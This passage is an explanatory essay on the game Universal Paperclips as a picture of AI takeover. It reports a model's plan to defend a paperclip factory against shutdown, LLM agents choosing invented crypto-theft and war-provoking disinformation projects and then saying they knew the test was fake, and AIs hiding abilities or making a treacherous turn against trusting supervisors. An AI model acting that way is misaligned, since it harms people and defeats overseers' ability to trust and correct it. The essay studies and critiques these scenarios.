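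The term "treacherous turn" and the paperclips do appear together in Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, which follows an AI called HQU through its training. In a passage reproduced on the forum page *Clippy²*, HQU reads an old story about an AI named Clippy, which works as intended until it makes a "treacherous turn" and starts manufacturing paperclips. HQU can easily play the role of Clippy, and because it has read so many similar texts on the internet, it develops the delusion that it may be Clippy.

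### The game in a model's training data

Writing about Lantz's game has turned up in the training data of a real language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) investigates which training texts most affected particular answers from a model. An influence function estimates how the model's parameters, and so its outputs, would change if a given text were added to the training data. One answer was a plan for making a large number of paperclips, in reply to a prompt that asked the model to think "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent". The plan is to build a massive automated factory, defend it against attempts to shut it down, and continue production until resources run out.

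The list of the five most influential texts for a model with 52 billion parameters begins with a passage from Vice's essay on *Universal Paperclips*. The others are Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, an interview about abolishing suffering, a piece on machine self-awareness, and an explanation of why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power. The piece on self-awareness is closer to the drones scene than the Vice passage is, because it suggests that an AI might conceal its abilities until it was well protected from human intervention. A model with 810 million parameters seems to have matched little more than words, since one of its top five texts repeats "paper" hundreds of times.

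This evidence is limited. The Vice passage is about the Drifters and the end of the universe, and doesn't mention the HypnoDrones. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and they analyzed the model before fine-tuning, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the answer. They generally found that influence is spread over many texts, so the essay can't have produced the plan by itself. But the larger model seems to have drawn on writing about AIs with inhuman goals when prompted to reason like one, and some of that writing is about this game.

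### Language models as players

Several people have also had language models play the game. *Can Current LLMs Be Trusted to Produce Paperclips Safely*, a LessWrong post, describes PaperclipGPT, a program that turned the game's screen into text, sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4 and carried out the actions it chose. The Hypno Harmonics project appeared about 40 minutes and 636,000 clips into the run. GPT-4's next plan included it, after some wire and an AutoClipper. The plan commented that it "could be a beneficial project to increase sales" and contained no ethical objection. The programmer stopped the run after a million clips and about $20 in costs, well before the game reached the HypnoDrones.

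The programmer then tested whether a model would refuse a project on ethical grounds. The HypnoDrones release didn't suit this test because its only description is "A new era of trust", so a model that chose it wouldn't know what it was choosing. The programmer therefore kept Hypno Harmonics and invented two worse projects: a theft from cryptocurrency accounts, and a disinformation campaign to start a third world war, which would raise demand because weapons need paperclips. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose all three projects on the first or second attempt, although the prompt said that the factory was real.

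When the programmer asked why they had chosen the war, all three models answered that they had known the factory wasn't real. That may be true, or they may have produced the explanation afterwards, and their answers don't settle which. Any test of this kind has the same difficulty, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. The game doesn't depict this problem, because its supervisors never test the AI.

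The instructions probably affected the result as well. They set maximum production as the goal and didn't mention ethics. The prompt for the original run also advised the model to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they did. A player who followed that advice would release the drones as soon as there was enough trust, and no doubt many people have released them to find out what would happen.

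Others have used the game to test competence. The Decoder's *AI researcher tests Claude's ability to play humanity-destroying game with mixed results* describes how Ethan Mollick let Claude 3.5 Sonnet play by looking at screenshots and clicking buttons. Claude worked out the game on its own and followed a strategy for hours, but made a basic mistake. Mollick said it felt like delegating a task rather than managing one. GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) are far less capable than today's models, so neither trial shows how well an AI would play now.

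A benchmark site, *Universal Paperclips — AI Performance Review*, has AI models write a program that plays the game using only what a player could see. The site imitates a management memo, in which candidates who complete the task get promoted and "the rest are recycled". Completing the game requires releasing the drones, so a model that refused would fail the benchmark.

The programmer Omar Sanseviero reworked the scene in *The ML Game*, a parody set in machine-learning research. Papers replace wire, interns replace AutoClippers, and a Twitter influencer replaces Hypno Harmonics. The player develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of drones, and can then spend 50 trust either to open-source it, for "A new era of trust and collaborations", or to profit from it, for "A new era of corporations and profit". Both choices end with the message "Was that the right decision?" Unlike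 Lantz's AI, which releases the drones and frees itself, the AGI does nothing, and the people who built it decide what happens next.

Critics still recommend the original game. Warren (2026) returned to it that September in *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation* and found that "the joke lands harder" now.

### How good a picture is it?

The scene is most convincing about supervision. The supervisors see output, cures and gifts, and their trust in the AI grows in response. They know that it makes paperclips, but they never ask whether it cares about anything else, so the AI doesn't have to lie to them. By the reasoning about odds above, they can watch trust rise from 2 to 100 without learning anything about what the AI will do when it no longer needs them. GPT-4's comment on Hypno Harmonics shows a similar omission. GPT-4 checked that the company had the resources for the project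 and that sales would probably benefit, and went ahead.

The trust score is much less realistic. *Universal Paperclips* uses a single counter, so a point earned with a limerick is worth as much as a point earned with a cure for cancer. People usually trust each other with particular things. A hospital that trusts a surgeon to operate doesn't let her run the payroll. Because the game uses one number both for extra memory and for a worldwide fleet of drones, the supervisors never have to make a separate decision about the drones. They also can't become suspicious, because trust falls only when the AI spends it. The counter does capture well how a betrayal uses up years of goodwill at once.

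The game uses hypnosis in place of an explanation of how the AI takes over, and someone who doubts that an AI could take over is likely to doubt this step in particular. Gwern's story goes to the other extreme and gives technical detail even for HQU's origins. HQU starts from random transformations of binary gibberish and, driven by rewards in a wide range of simulated games, reinvents layered neural networks. A reader who knows the field can dispute that account, but the game gives too little detail about the HypnoDrones for a similar critique.

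The AI also has no serious competition. Its rivals in the first stage are companies, which it buys, and the supervisors have no second AI to check on the first. An essay in Rhizome describes this "singleton scenario" as remote, using Bostrom's term for a single power that controls everything. It also questions whether such an advanced AI would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions, and predicts that any such AI would see humanity as a resource to harness rather than eradicate.

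The doubt about intentions doesn't apply to the game, where the AI understands what people want but doesn't want to serve them. The argument about resources works for the first stage, when people are useful as customers and as a source of trust. But an AI that values only paperclips would keep people only while they produced more clips than it could make from their atoms and their planet, and Rhizome gives no reason to expect that to last.

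A sudden turn may not be the most likely way for people to lose control, either. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has worked on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of what they do. He expects that people will notice AIs' biases but that almost everybody will still find AIs the most trustworthy source of information. The first stage of the game is a fair picture of this process, since the AI already has a monopoly, a large investment fund and the credit for world peace before the drones are released. However, Duvenaud also thinks that treacherous-turn risk is still under-funded, and that gradual disempowerment is much less "shovel-ready" as a field of research.

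The game's AI never changes its goal. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested Google's Gemini on a version of the paperclip problem, as part of a set of questions drawn from 824 films, series, novels and science books, including *Superintelligence*. The question cast Gemini as an AI built to optimize paperclip production that could convert all atoms, including humans, for that purpose. Given a list of rules called a constitution, Gemini rejected the answers that put paperclips first. It accepted halting to ask its creators for guidance, finding harmless methods, and even departing from its original instructions. The human judges agreed with it on all of these answers. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini's choices matched human judgments 95.8% of the time with a constitution and 79.4% without one, while the decisions in the original stories matched them 21.2% of the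 time.

However, a questionnaire doesn't test how a model behaves. The questions are also based on a language model's recall of the works, and some contain errors. The one on *The Terminator* gives the machine the wrong motive for its nuclear strike. The paperclip question explicitly includes humans among the atoms to be used, while the game presents the drones with a cheerful slogan, so a model could answer the question correctly and still release the drones.

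Another result from Sermanet and colleagues is more relevant to fixed goals. With adversarial prompts, the model without a constitution matched human judgments only 23.3% of the time, and adding a constitution raised that to 92.3%. Lantz's AI pursues paperclips regardless of its instructions. A model whose choices depend this much on instructions is a poor match for a paperclip maximizer, though that dependence is still a problem for its overseers.

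The usual reply to such objections is that the game takes narrative licence, as Wired grants, to make players feel one idea. Yudkowsky values the game for this because he thinks it important for people to understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". He said that if this planet ends up with a tombstone, part of the inscription may be that "they didn't really understand what it's like to be a paperclip maximizer". A realistic takeover would make this harder to understand, because players who had to plan a conquest would be thinking about people the whole time, while the AI thinks of them only as demand and trust. The AI's goal also has to be fixed, because players need to share it for a few hours to understand the AI.

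Artistic licence is a better excuse for the hypnosis than for the game's portrayal of the supervisors. Lantz could have replaced the drones with any other irresistible weapon and the scene would play the same way. But if he had given the supervisors a second AI that reported to them, or let trust fall when they noticed something odd, they might have refused the release, and the player would have had to find out what happens after a refusal.
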